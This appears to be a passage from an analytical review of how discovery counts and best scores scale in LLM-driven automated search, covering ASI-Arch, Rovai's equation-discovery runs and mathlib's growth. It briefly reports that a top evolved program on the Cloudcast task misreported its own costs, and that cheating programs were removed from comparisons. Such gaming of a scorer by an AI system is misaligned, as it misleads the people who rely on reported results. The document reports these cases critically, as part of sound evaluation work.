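Depth works best on the first and third tasks, and a balance of depth and width works best on the second. Xing and colleagues suggest that width helps when the model rarely produces the right kind of solution, because a wide search is more likely to include at least one good starting point. The constants in their formula differ across tasks and models, and the R² ranges from 0.72 to 0.92. They present the formula as an after-the-fact description of these results.

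The formula is also limited as a law of discovery because it can only describe how a search catches up with known results. Once a search beats the published record, 1 − V becomes negative and has no logarithm. Xing and colleagues fitted the formula only to results below 97% of the record, although one of their methods averaged slightly above the record on circle packing.

### Rankings that change with the budget

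If methods improve at different rates, a comparison at one budget may pick the wrong winner. Oved and colleagues found this on several of their five tasks. On Cloudcast, a task of planning cheap data transfers between cloud servers, the method EvoX had the lowest expected score from one run and the highest from 40. Its score rose by 53%, compared with 14% for OpenEvolve and 6% for AdaEvolve.

A later audit by the same group casts some doubt on that reversal. It found that EvoX's top program on Cloudcast had misreported its own costs in runs with the same methods and settings. A smaller reversal on the triangle problem is more reliable because the scorer checks the solutions properly. AdaEvolve led after one run there, and EvoX led narrowly after 40.

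The best way to split the budget between runs and proposals per run also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on a task about scheduling work for language models, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 each. A curve from one run of one method, such as ASI-Arch's, therefore cannot show how the best score grows in automated search generally.

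### Counting tokens instead of proposals

Plotting the best result against the number of proposals can also mislead, because proposals differ in how much compute they use. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tokens the language model processed per proposal. Evolutionary search took 16,000 to 39,000, depending on the method and task. Independent sampling, which writes each program from the task description alone, took only 4,000 to 6,000. The difference arises mainly because evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs and grow during a run. Comparing the two at equal numbers of proposals gives evolution nearly six times as much compute.

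The group repeated the comparison with equal tokens and removed programs that cheated. Evolution's best score was at most 5% higher in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on the triangle problem, it was 23% to 28% higher. Evolution's scores were still rising at the largest budget the group could compare, so its advantage might grow in longer searches.

With the cheating programs removed, evolution's average lead over independent sampling was 9% when both methods made the same number of proposals and 7% when both used the same number of tokens. Independent sampling made almost six times as many attempts in the equal-token comparison. By then its best score had nearly stopped improving, and the last doubling of samples had raised it by between 0% and 3.6%.

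How much evolution helps also depends on the language model. On the three tasks about computer systems, its average lead at equal tokens was about 2% with GPT-5 mini but 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Measuring compute in a fair unit makes such comparisons more meaningful, but it does not guarantee that a result from one model will hold for another.

If prompts grow longer during a search, discoveries that increase linearly with the number of proposals would increase less than linearly with the number of tokens. The effect is probably small in ASI-Arch, where training each candidate takes several GPU-hours. It could be large in searches for equations or short programs, which take little compute to test.

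### A flattening score beside a linear count

The best-so-far curves are much more alike in general shape than in formula across the studies. Meta's agents, the contest programs, the parallel teams and the equation searches all gained less from later compute than from earlier compute. Some of this slowdown occurs because percentile ranks, accuracies and many optimisation scores have upper limits. A score without a limit might keep rising for longer.

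The number of discoveries can still grow linearly when candidates only have to beat a fixed baseline, as in ASI-Arch. In Wang and colleagues' network task, the scores of separate agents averaged 52.1, with a standard deviation of 11.8. If the scores were normally distributed and any score above 60 counted as a discovery, about a quarter of the agents would make one, so 10 agents would yield 2.5 discoveries on average and 100 would yield 25. The expected best score would rise only from about 70 to 82, with each additional agent raising it by less.

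## Does rule discovery in algebra and logic level off?

ASI-Arch's discovery count comes from a single run that used a lot of compute. Rovai's May 2026 study of equation discovery used far less. It searched for equations with a short program and no language model, and all of its experiments together took about 45 minutes on eight processor cores. Rovai could therefore collect 592 runs and look for a common growth curve.

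Rovai concludes that the number of discoveries levels off in some settings and keeps following a power law in others. The case for levelling off is weak. A saturating curve fits the program's longest runs well in hindsight, but a power law fitted to their early steps predicted the rest better. The clearest slowdown is in a human-written mathematics library, and it began when volunteers finished moving their old files into a new version of the library.

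### How the program finds a rule

The program works in arithmetic, Boolean logic (expressions that are either true or false) and list processing. Rovai calls each of these domains a substrate. A substrate includes the expressions the program can write, the test a new rule must pass and the rules the program starts with.

A rule replaces a longer expression with a shorter one that always has the same value. At each step, the program generates a batch of expressions and simplifies each one with its current rules, stopping when no rule applies or after 48 simplification steps. It then groups the expressions that end in the same form. For example, if the program already has the rules that A + 0 can become A and A·1 can become A, where A stands for any expression, it puts (x·1) + (y + 0) and x + y in the same group because both end as x + y.

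The program takes the longest and shortest members of the group and checks whether they have equal values. In Boolean logic, it tries all eight combinations of true and false for three variables. In the other two domains, it tries 12 random sets of values. If the expressions agree, the program replaces the variables with placeholders to get a new rule, (A·1) + (B + 0) → A + B. Depending on the settings, a filter then either accepts every such rule or rejects those that seem redundant. The program keeps parts of the accepted rules to build later candidates, so it is a very simple discovery loop.

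In Rovai's pseudocode, the program pairs two expressions only if its existing rules already simplify them to the same form. Every new rule therefore ultimately follows from the rules the program started with. Mathematicians also derive theorems from axioms, so this can still count as discovery. But the new rules are shortcuts, and many of them may be trivial. In ASI-Arch, by contrast, training a network gives a result that nobody could have worked out from the earlier designs alone.

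### Three domains, three exponents

Rovai fitted a power law to the growth of the rule collection in each run. The exponent averaged 0.71 in arithmetic, 0.78 in Boolean logic and 0.36 in lists. At those values, doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of rules by about 1.6 in arithmetic, 1.7 in Boolean logic and 1.3 in lists.

An exponent below 1 may not mean diminishing returns here, as it normally would, because the count includes the starting rules. The program needs some of these because without any rules, no two different expressions would simplify to the same form. Suppose a run starts with 20 rules and finds two more at every step. The total rises from 22 after the first step to 60 after the twentieth, the same increase as under a power law with an exponent of about 0.33. Subtracting the starting rules gives an exponent of exactly 1. The distortion is largest in short or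 slow runs, so it may also explain part of the gap between lists and the other two domains.

The average for lists probably also mixes two kinds of run. The filter against redundant rules sped up growth in arithmetic and Boolean logic but stopped it in lists. Rovai's explanation is that list rules are very specific about types (whether something is a number, a list or a function), and the filter rejected candidates more often for type mismatches than for real redundancy. If half of the list runs stalled with exponents near zero, the other half would have to average 0.72, almost the same as in arithmetic, to give the overall mean of 0.36.

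### Predicting growth from the settings

Rovai next tested whether the exponent can be predicted from the program's settings, which are the method of generating candidates, the filter, the maximum nesting depth of expressions and the number of candidates per step. Rovai fitted a statistical model to some of the runs and used it to predict the exponents of others. Within a single domain, the predictions had an R² of about 0.82, accounting for most of the variation between runs. This is the best-supported finding in the study, and it could help in deciding how to allocate computing time for a similar program.

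The predictions failed when Rovai trained the model on arithmetic and Boolean logic and applied it to lists. R² fell to about −0.84, which means the model's squared errors were about 1.84 times as large as those from guessing the average list exponent for every run.

The failure is partly due to the lower average in lists. A model fitted to data with averages of 0.71 and 0.78 will tend to predict values near 0.75, which is about 0.39 too high for lists. It could get a negative R² even if it ranked the settings correctly. But the ranking changed too, because the filter had opposite effects in arithmetic and lists. Someone who switched the filter on because it had helped in arithmetic would have stopped the search in lists.

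Rovai regards the result as suggestive and does not claim that all such predictions must fail. It comes from a single transfer from two toy domains to a third, and a model trained on 20 domains might learn which features of a domain matter. Still, the result is the main reason Rovai advises reporting the constants of a discovery curve as specific to one setting.

### An equation for running out of rules

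To explain why growth might slow down, Rovai proposes this equation:

dN/dt = K·N^k·e^(−μN)

Here N is the number of rules, t is the number of steps and K sets the overall rate. The factor N^k represents recombination, in which existing rules provide parts for new ones. If k is positive, having more rules speeds up discovery.

The factor e^(−μN) represents exhaustion. A rule covers the expressions it can simplify, and μ is the share of all possible expressions that a typical rule covers. For example, adding any of ten terms, one of which is 0, to any of the same ten gives 100 sums. The rule A + 0 → A covers the ten sums that end in 0, so its share is 0.1. If ten rules each cover a random tenth of the sums, the chance that none covers a given sum is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. With N rules, the chance is (1 − μ)^N, which is close to e^(−μN) when μ is small. Rovai assumes that new rules come from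 expressions no existing rule covers, and multiplies this chance by the recombination factor.

Rovai calls the derivation heuristic because it assumes that rules cover the space evenly and independently. Real rules overlap a lot. A more basic problem is that the pseudocode seems to work in the opposite way to the derivation. Two different expressions can end in the same form only if an existing rule has simplified at least one of them, so the program needs some coverage to find anything. Wider coverage could therefore speed up the search, at least until the filter began rejecting the results.

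### The measured exponents do not fit

The equation makes a prediction about short runs that we can compare with the measured exponents. While N is much smaller than 1/μ, the exponential factor stays close to 1 and the equation becomes dN/dt = K·N^k. Collecting the N terms gives N^(−k) dN = K dt. For k below 1, integrating from N = 0 gives

N = [(1 − k)·K·t]^(1/(1−k))

This is a power law with exponent b = 1/(1 − k). The exponent is 1 when k is 0 and rises with k, reaching 2 when k is 0.5, so growth should be linear or faster for any k from 0 up to 1. All three measured averages are below 1, which would require k to be −0.41 in arithmetic, −0.28 in Boolean logic and −1.78 in lists. A negative k means that, from the start, each rule makes the next one harder to find, which is the opposite of recombination.

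The starting rules may explain some of the mismatch, since they lower the measured exponents. Exhaustion would also lower them if it had already begun to slow the search, but Rovai's fits to the short runs show no clear sign of it. After Rovai excluded unstable fits, the average μ was −0.006 in arithmetic, −0.009 in Boolean logic and 0.009 in lists, with standard deviations between 0.017 and 0.044. None of these averages is distinguishable from zero, so the short runs provide almost no information about when the search would level off.

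The same numbers weaken Rovai's explanation of the filter. The explanation relies on μ being much smaller in lists than in the other domains, but the list average is the highest of the three.

### A slowdown without a ceiling

Even if the equation were right, it would not make the count level off. The case k = 0 is easy to solve. Rearranging gives e^(μN) dN = K dt, and integrating from N = 0 gives

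N = ln(1 + μKt)/μ

This curve keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Late in the search, each doubling of the number of steps adds about 0.69/μ rules. Other values of k do not produce a ceiling either, because the rate K·N^k·e^(−μN) is above zero for every positive N. If the count approached a limit, the program would still be finding rules at a steady rate near it, and the count would eventually pass that limit.

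The curve Rovai fitted to the data, N = a·t^k/(1 + μ·t^k), does have a ceiling, at a/μ. It is not a solution of the equation, and its letters have different meanings. Its k is the exponent of early growth over time, and its μ is no longer the share of expressions that a rule covers. For the short runs, the fitted k averaged between 0.88 and 0.95. Those are plausible exponents for growth over time, but in the equation a k of 0.88 would make the count grow as roughly the eighth power of time.

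The table compares the two formulas using invented constants, chosen so that both searches start at ten rules per step and have found the same total number of rules after ten steps.

| Steps | Solution of the equation with k = 0 | Fitted curve with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 69 |
| 100 | 240 | 184 |
| 1,000 | 462 | 221 |
| 10,000 | 691 | 225 |

Both curves bend, and they might be indistinguishable in noisy data over the first hundred steps. After 10,000 steps, one search has found three times as many rules as the other and is still finding more. A good fit to the curve with a ceiling is therefore evidence that discovery slows, but it does not establish that the number of rules has a limit.

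### Five long runs

Some of the short runs in Rovai's comparison of four curves had only eight steps. The power law fitted best in 16% of the short runs overall. That share rose to 43% under the settings where new rules build most strongly on earlier ones, but even there another curve fitted best more often than not.

Rovai therefore examined five runs of 500 steps. All came from the list domain and used similar settings, because long runs in the other domains took too much time. The saturating curve fit all five full runs better than the power law did.

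Rovai then made a held-out forecast by fitting each curve to the first 100 steps of a run and testing how well it predicted the next 400. The power law did better in all five.

The forecasts are better evidence than the fits to complete runs. With 500 data points, the criterion used for those fits favors adding a constant if it reduces the squared error by at least 0.4%. That threshold would be reasonable for independent measurements, but the points of a running total are not independent. If the 500 points contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the reduction would have to be nearly 10%. Rovai also estimated the uncertainty by resampling the data and got narrow ranges for k and μ in four of the five runs, but those ranges may be too narrow because the points are not independent.

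The saturating curve becomes a power law when μ is zero, so if it forecasts worse than the power law, the likely reason is that its fit to the first 100 steps included a bend that the next 400 steps did not follow. Rovai takes the forecasts to mean that the runs had not reached saturation within 500 steps, and describes the saturating form as "consistent with, not confirmed". That is fair, but it means the toy experiments have not demonstrated any levelling off.

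A comparison with Popper, an existing program that learns logical rules from examples, gives little evidence about whether rule discovery levels off. The total number of rules Popper learned grew almost linearly over six tasks, with an exponent of 0.954 and an R² of 0.997, but any program that needed a similar number of rules for each task would produce much the same line. Rovai also calls the comparison weak.

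### Steps are not compute

Rovai's curves show growth per step, but the steps take very different amounts of time. A step took about 0.1 milliseconds in lists when the program had fewer than 50 rules. In arithmetic, with more than 500 rules and the most demanding settings, a step took up to 10 seconds, or 100,000 times as long. One reason is that a larger collection gives the program more rules to try on every expression.

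Measuring growth against compute instead of steps can lower the exponent considerably. If the time per step is proportional to the number of rules, and the number of rules after t steps grows as t^b, then total computing time grows as t^(1+b), and the number of rules grows as computing time to the power b/(1 + b). Linear growth by step would become growth with the square root of compute, and an exponent of 0.71 by step would become about 0.42.

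The real times may follow a different pattern, since Rovai gives only the two extremes. But as long as later steps take longer, returns to compute diminish faster than returns to steps.

### Why mathlib slowed down

Rovai also looked for saturation in two real libraries of mathematics. The larger is mathlib, which volunteers write in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every proof. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, describe it as perhaps the fastest-growing library of its kind. Rovai counted the new files in each of 60 months (9,701 in total), fitted curves to the first 30 months and used them to predict the rest. The saturating curve had an error of 3,279, about a seventh of the power law's 23,896. Rovai considers this the strongest piece of evidence for saturation in the study.

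However, the first 30 months include a one-off translation of the whole library, which the community had to do because Lean 4 replaced Lean 3 and could not read the older files. According to Baanen and colleagues, the large-scale part of this work began in October or November 2022 and moved about a dozen files a day for ten months. That is roughly 3,600 files, more than a third of all the additions that Rovai counted. The other 6,100 or so arrived over 50 months, at about a third of the translation's monthly pace.

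*Plots of mathlib4 and lean4 lines of code over time* (Mennicken, 2024) charts the library's size. One reader asked whether a policy change had caused the slowdown around July 2023. Yaël Dillies, a contributor, replied that the translation, known as the port, had ended. The community had declared it complete on 16 July 2023.

The port probably explains most of the saturating curve's advantage. A power law fitted to a slow start and then a surge of translated files would predict ever faster growth, while a saturating curve could bend to follow the return to an ordinary pace. But growth slowed because contributors had finished translating a fixed stock of old files, which is no evidence that they were running out of mathematics to add.

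Growth since the port looks much steadier. Mennicken found that the number of lines was rising at a "fairly consistent rate", with no sign that the library's size or complexity was slowing it down. That finding covers only the first year after the port, and Mennicken read it off a chart without fitting a curve. A forecast starting in August 2023 would test saturation much better, and Rovai's monthly data should already be enough to run one.

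### Files, lines and commits

The shape of mathlib's growth also depends on whether one counts lines or new files. In an appendix, Rovai fitted a power law to the number of lines at three dates: about 170,000 in 2020, a million in 2023 and 2.1 million in late 2025. The exponent was 2.87, which means growth was speeding up. For new files, a curve that levels off fitted better. Rovai calls the three-point fit "statistically vacuous", and it also includes the port, so neither result is a reliable guide to the underlying trend.

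New files are a rough measure of new mathematics. Van Doorn's thread *2 million* (2025) includes a count of 7,208 Lean files in early November 2025, about six months before Rovai's data ends. Six more months at the average rate would add around 970, leaving the total about 1,500 short of 9,701. Many of the additions were therefore probably existing files that contributors had renamed or split, or files they later removed. In Mennicken's discussion, Scott Carnahan noticed that about half of the lines credited to him came from splitting up other people's files.

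Even the current number of files depends on how they are counted. In July 2025, *7000 files* (Lau, 2025) reported about 7,000 from one source and 6,665 from another, mainly because the higher figure included some supporting packages. A 5% difference would matter little for a single count, but it could create a false bend in the trend if the counting method changed partway through a series.

A count of theorems would be closer to a count of discoveries. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions, but only as current totals. In a 2021 discussion among contributors about measuring growth, Rob Lewis explained that an accurate history of such counts would require compiling the library for every past change, which would take weeks. Searching the text for words such as "theorem" is quicker, but it counts a renamed theorem as one removal and one addition.

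The same discussion contains an early version of the disagreement over curves. Commelin (2021), in *mathlib growth*, saw stable, linear growth in the number of lines, while Floris van Doorn pointed out that the number of commits (saved sets of changes to the files) per month was rising. Both could be right if the typical commit was getting smaller. Arthur Paulino suggested that as the library grew, there might be less room for new contributions, and people would turn to tidying and simplifying what was already there. Growth could plausibly level off that way, but the library has since passed two million lines.

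This matters for Rovai's other library, mathcomp, because there he counted commits instead of new files. Mathcomp is written for Rocq, a proof checker formerly called Coq, and at about 150,000 lines it is much smaller than mathlib. It received 3,083 commits over 129 months. The power law forecast far better than the saturating curve, with an error of 471 compared with 31,704. In the fit to the whole period, μ was zero, which reduces the saturating curve to a power law.

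An error 67 times as large suggests that the fit to the early months gave a μ well away from zero. A positive μ would have predicted a slowdown that did not happen, and a negative one would have made the curve rise too steeply. Either way, half of a library's history was not enough to estimate the curve's bend.

Rovai concludes from the two libraries that the right curve depends on the setting. The choice of measure could also explain the difference. Commits include corrections, documentation and maintenance, as Rovai acknowledges, and these would continue even if nobody added another theorem. Using the same measure for both libraries, either new files or commits, would separate the two explanations.

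### A limit set by people

Monthly growth in both libraries depends on how many people contribute and how much time they have. In mathlib, it also depends on review, because every change needs approval from one of about 30 maintainers, most of whom have other jobs. Baanen and colleagues reported about 1,500 proposed changes still open in August 2025. If review is the bottleneck, the number of files per month could stay flat even if far more new mathematics were available or contributors were writing it faster.

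AI systems can now write formal mathematics without that limit. In *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, Axiom Math describes how teams of AI agents translated a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean, released in November 2026. Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to verify Fermat's Last Theorem, on average producing as many lines every two days as mathlib's contributors had in eight years. Mathlib's monthly pace was therefore not limited by a shortage of theorems that a computer could check.

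More lines of code do not necessarily mean more useful mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem and other mathematicians are unlikely to build on the code. They also describe a sphere-packing project whose members tried to clean up AI-generated proofs, then found it easier to discard them and start again, still with AI help. Axiom Math designed its library for reuse, so it may prove more useful. Rovai's rule count has the same weakness as these line counts, because a shortcut adds one to the total whether it saves work in thousands of later steps or is never used again.

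### A claim that is hard to test

Rovai proposes, as a working idea for future research, that the count follows a saturating power law whose constants depend on the setting, and that the bend becomes visible once the search has reached saturation. That last condition makes the idea very hard to refute, because a search that keeps growing may not have reached saturation yet.

Rovai suggests making it testable by calculating μ before the run. The possible expressions follow a grammar, so one could in principle count how many a rule covers from its length and number of variables. A short rule such as A + 0 → A covers far more expressions than a long, specific one. Averaging over typical rules would give a predicted μ, and the prediction would be wrong if the discovery curve bent much earlier or later than predicted. Rovai has not done this calculation, which would need to account for overlaps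 between rules and for the kinds of rule the program finds.

A system such as ASI-Arch would be harder to analyse this way because its free-form code has no short grammar from which to count the possibilities. Rovai notes that someone would first have to redefine μ for a program that makes proposals partly at random, and suggests trying this on DreamCoder or AlphaProof, which use neural networks to guide searches for programs and proofs. The 592 runs include no such test, so they cannot show whether or when ASI-Arch's count would level off.

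## Why might the fitted numbers hold only for one setting?

Anyone who uses a curve fitted to one search to predict another must assume that its constants stay the same, whether they are the slope of a straight line, the exponent of a power law or the ceiling of a saturating curve. If the constants change with the setting, the fitted curve gives no usable prediction for other settings.

Rovai draws this conclusion from the rule-discovery experiments. Commenting on the original ASI-Arch claim, Rovai recommends that "any discovery-scaling claim should be reported with substrate-conditional parameters", meaning that researchers should state which substrate the constants belong to. The advice is sensible, but it rests mainly on a failed attempt to use runs in two toy domains to predict growth in the third, lists, and Rovai has not tested it on LLM-driven search.

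Rovai found a partial remedy: adding each run's domain to the statistical model and training it on data from all three domains raised its R² to 0.88. But the domain label helps only after someone has collected runs in that domain. Forecasters usually want the exponent for a domain nobody has searched yet, and the label can't supply it.

### The substrate and the searcher

A substrate has more parts in architecture search than in Rovai's toy domains. The table lists the main ones for ASI-Arch.

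| Part of the substrate | In ASI-Arch | Why the count might change |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Linear attention, starting from DeltaNet | Some families leave more room for improvement |
| Model size and training text | 20 million parameters and a billion tokens, then 340 million parameters | Designs that win at one size may lose at another |
| The bar | DeltaNet's results | A stronger baseline lowers the hit rate |
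| Starting literature | About 150 notes from 100 papers | More known techniques are available to combine |
| Novelty check | Comparison with the five most similar earlier ideas | A stricter check removes more repeats before training |

The fitted numbers may also depend on hardware. Jeong and colleagues trained each candidate on a single graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, which they note may have favored small architectures.

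The searcher is the system that looks for designs in this setting, including the proposer model, the rule for choosing parents and the method of analysing results. Its boundary is sometimes unclear. Rovai treats the filter against redundant rules as a setting of the program, but ASI-Arch's novelty check determines which ideas become experiments, so it works more like part of the test. In AgentNAS, the language model builds the search space as well as proposing designs, and the method failed with Haiku and Qwen3.6, which were not capable enough to build one.

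The distinction still matters because a fitted curve's constants need updating when a new language model comes out if they depend on the searcher, and for each new research problem if they depend on the substrate.

Searchers differ even when the substrate stays the same. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including route planning and equation discovery. On each task, every model started with the same candidates and had 30 rounds of ten proposals. Models' performance without search explained only part of the variation in their final scores. DeepSeek-V3, for example, led after the first round but did not make the largest gains. The share of rounds that set a new record explained about twice as much of the variation, partly because a search that sets more records will usually finish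 higher. The models are now old, but the experiment shows that the substrate alone isn't enough to identify a curve.

Xu, Mi and colleagues, the group behind ASI-Arch, report a similar division in tests of their more general system. The starting literature mainly sped up early improvement, while the rule for choosing earlier designs strongly affected how long improvement lasted. If the discovery count behaves the same way, changing the library might shift the curve without altering its later slope. The tests tracked scores rather than discovery counts, though, so they do not establish this.

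### Where a local exponent could come from

There is a theoretical reason to expect exponents to vary. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a discovery loop as repeated sampling from a pool of possible finds, some much more common than others. Suppose the kth most common find has a probability proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1 (Zipf's law). After n samples, the search has probably made most of the finds whose probability is well above 1/n, or roughly the first n^(1/α). The number of samples needed to make D distinct finds therefore grows in proportion to D^α.

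In N = a·t^b, the exponent b is 1/α. Doubling the number of discoveries takes about 2.4 times as many samples when α = 1.25 (b = 0.8), and four times as many when α = 2 (b = 0.5). The formula is the same, but the exponent depends on how quickly the easy discoveries run out.

This model never gives exactly linear growth, because α is above 1. ASI-Arch's near-linear count could still fit the model if α were close to 1. The formula counts only distinct finds, so the count could also fit if many of the 105 designs repeated one another. Testing whether the model fits would require measuring α for linear attention.

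Even then, α would not depend on the substrate alone. Avestimehr and colleagues distinguish how hard a discovery is in principle from how often a particular system generates it, and their cost formula depends on what the system generates and accepts. A proposer model that has learned the linear attention literature well may often propose designs that another model almost never would, so the same substrate could have a different α for each model.

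In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about repeated attempts at mathematics problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Across a set of problems, however, the negative logarithm of the average success rate often falls as a power law, k^(−b). The model solves easy problems quickly, so the remaining failures come increasingly from very hard ones.

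The exponent b provably depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. It is 1 if the success rates are spread evenly from zero upwards, and smaller if many problems are nearly impossible for the model. Data from the Pythia family of language models on 128 problems fitted this explanation. Changing either the model or the problems can change the success rates, and therefore the exponent.

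This result concerns the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves, so it doesn't directly predict how many architectures a search will find. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent from the distribution of single-attempt success rates, with about a tenth of the error of an ordinary curve fit. A discovery researcher might use the same approach to make local constants less arbitrary, first measuring hit rates for different kinds of design and then predicting the growth curve from them.

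### One agent on three kinds of data

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) comes closest to a direct test in architecture search. Wijaya ran the same agent, powered by GPT-5.4, from the same starting design on three kinds of data: English text, protein sequences and SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters. In each of about 100 experiments per run, the agent changed the training program, trained a model with about 8.6 million parameters for five minutes and kept the change if the result improved. A second version of the agent could change only training settings, such as the learning rate, and not the architecture.

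On English, the full agent improved the loss by 0.030 bits per byte, and Wijaya attributes 81% of this to architecture changes. On molecules, the full agent improved it by only 0.010, while the restricted agent, which could not redesign the architecture, achieved 151% of that gain. Letting the agent redesign the architecture therefore helped on English but hurt on molecules, probably because it spent experiments on designs when better training settings were available. The differences on proteins were too small to show whether it helped or hurt.

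These comparisons use three to five runs per condition and measure the best score instead of the number of successes. They still show that architecture search can switch between helping and hurting when nothing changes except the data and their vocabulary and sequence length.

The designs themselves carried over much better. Wijaya moved 41 of the agent's innovations to the other kinds of data, and none made results worse by 1% or more. That is a loose standard, because 1% of the loss on molecules is more than half of the full agent's total improvement there. The test shows that the innovations did little harm elsewhere, but not that they helped. A search could also produce designs that work everywhere yet find them at very different rates in different settings, so a design's portability is weak evidence about the growth curve.

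Earlier work on architecture search found similar limits. *NAS-Bench-360* (2021) found that architecture rankings agreed closely across image-classification datasets but were uncorrelated across more varied tasks. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) covered 25 combinations of search space and dataset, and found that search settings tuned on one space often performed much worse on others. Both studied searches over fixed sets of designs, so language models might adapt better. But *EvoX* (2026), which covers nearly 200 tasks, describes the same problem in LLM-driven search, where a fixed strategy often fails to carry over between problems, or even between stages of one search.

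### Two comparisons in ASI-Arch's revision

In the revised ASI-Arch paper, Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code. Each system made 120 attempts with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the proposer model. About 45 of ASI-Arch's attempts (37.4%) produced usable designs, compared with about 10 of OpenEvolve's (8.3%). Since the baseline, model size and amount of training text were the same, most of the gap probably comes from the searcher, although ASI-Arch's library of papers may also have helped.

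A design counted as usable if it ran and met the architectural requirements, even if it did not beat DeltaNet, so the 37.4% figure doesn't measure how often the search found a better design. There is also only one total for each system, which isn't enough to tell whether its count grew linearly.

Even the ratio between the two slopes depends on whether effort is measured in attempts or usable designs. If 6% of usable designs became discoveries in both systems, ASI-Arch would make 4.5 times as many discoveries per attempt as the other system, but the same number per usable design.

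ASI-Arch also had better top results. Its lowest loss was 6.4% below DeltaNet's, compared with 0.9% for OpenEvolve, and its best benchmark average was 9.2% above DeltaNet's, compared with 6.2%. ASI-Arch would have some of this advantage just from producing more usable designs. If both systems drew designs from the same normal distribution, the best of 45 would on average be about 0.7 standard deviations better than the best of 10.

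In the other comparison, Xu and colleagues had their system summarise what the 105 successful DeltaNet variants had in common as design rules, then apply those rules to three other model families at 340 million parameters. The families were GLA (linear attention with gates), Mamba2 (a state-space model) and HGRN2 (a recurrent network).

| Family | Original average | Average after applying the rules | Gain |
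|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 45.55 | 47.60 | 2.05 |
| Mamba2 | 47.84 | 48.19 | 0.35 |
| HGRN2 | 47.67 | 47.81 | 0.14 |

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. GLA resembles DeltaNet more closely, so the rules fit it more naturally, while Mamba2 and HGRN2 are already highly optimised and have stabilising mechanisms that may conflict with the new ones. The scores fit the second reason well, because GLA remains slightly below the unmodified Mamba2 and HGRN2 even after its large gain. Much of that gain may reflect how far behind GLA started.

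The smaller gains may not be real, because sampling error on an average of these eight tests is just under 0.4 points and the modified HGRN2 has worse perplexity on one of the two language tests. The GLA result is much stronger, since perplexity on Wikipedia text also fell from 30.83 to 27.48.

Xu and colleagues report only one selected variant per family and don't count successes over a series of experiments, so these gains can't be read as slopes. To measure slopes, they would need to run the full search on each family, using that family's own design as the baseline. The gains do make it plausible that the slopes differ, since far more modifications might beat GLA than Mamba2.

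### The case for a shared law

Hambardzumyan and colleagues had to refit two of the three constants in the AIRA2 formula for agents and hours when they applied it to another language model. Their evidence therefore only partly supports their more optimistic view that the formula is a scaling law that carries over between models.

However, both models worked on the same 30 competitions, so the searcher changed but the substrate did not. The result therefore does not contradict Rovai, who is concerned with changes of substrate. The researchers also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks from a separate collection, AIRS-Bench. Fitting the formula to the progress of those runs would be a useful first test on a second substrate.

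A more serious objection is that fitting separate constants to each setting can make a scaling law impossible to refute. If researchers can choose a new slope and exponent for each of ten settings, they have 20 constants to adjust, and almost any set of smoothly rising discovery counts will appear to follow a power law.

The law can be more informative if researchers restrict which constants may vary between settings. They could allow each setting its own slope but require a common exponent, which leaves 11 constants for ten settings. Two settings with clearly different exponents would refute that version. Researchers could also fix the constants early in each run and test the law's forecasts against held-out results.

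It matters whether a new setting changes only the constants or also the form of the curve. If every setting follows a power law, researchers can estimate the local constants from a pilot run. If some settings follow a power law and others level off, they must also use the pilot to determine which curve applies. This is much harder because candidate laws can match at small scale and then diverge sharply, as *SLDBench v2* (2026) points out in its work on AI agents that look for scaling laws.

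Rovai argues that both the constants and the form change. The evidence that the constants change is stronger, since the contrast between the two mathematics libraries has other possible explanations.

### A forecast with the wrong constants

These differences matter if, for example, a forecaster applies ASI-Arch's hit rate of about 5.9% to a new model family and predicts 296 discoveries from 5,000 experiments.

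Now suppose the new family's baseline is stronger. If candidate scores follow a normal distribution, a hit rate of 5.9% means that the threshold for a discovery is 1.56 standard deviations above the average candidate's score. Raising the threshold by half a standard deviation cuts the hit rate to about 2.0%. The search would then make 98 discoveries, a third of the forecast, with the same proposer model and the same quality of candidates.

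The table compares this case with two others, power-law growth with an exponent of 0.8 and a saturating curve with a ceiling of 300. Both are set to match ASI-Arch's total after 1,773 experiments.

| Setting | 1,773 experiments | 5,000 experiments | 50,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch's slope | 105 | 296 | 2,961 |
| Stronger baseline | 35 | 98 | 983 |
| Exponent of 0.8 | 105 | 241 | 1,518 |
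| Ceiling of 300 | 105 | 181 | 281 |

With the stronger baseline, the forecast is always about three times the true total. With the lower exponent or the ceiling, the error grows as the search gets longer. At 50,000 experiments, the forecast is nearly twice the true total with the lower exponent and more than ten times with the ceiling.

A pilot run of 200 experiments would largely correct the forecast error caused by the stronger baseline. It would yield about four discoveries instead of the 12 expected at ASI-Arch's hit rate, and a result that low would occur only about 1% of the time at that rate. But the same pilot could make the forecast worse if the exponent were 0.8. Discoveries come faster early on under that curve, so the pilot would yield about 18. A straight-line forecast from that result would predict about 460 discoveries from 5,000 experiments, when the true total would be 241.

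### An experiment that would decide it

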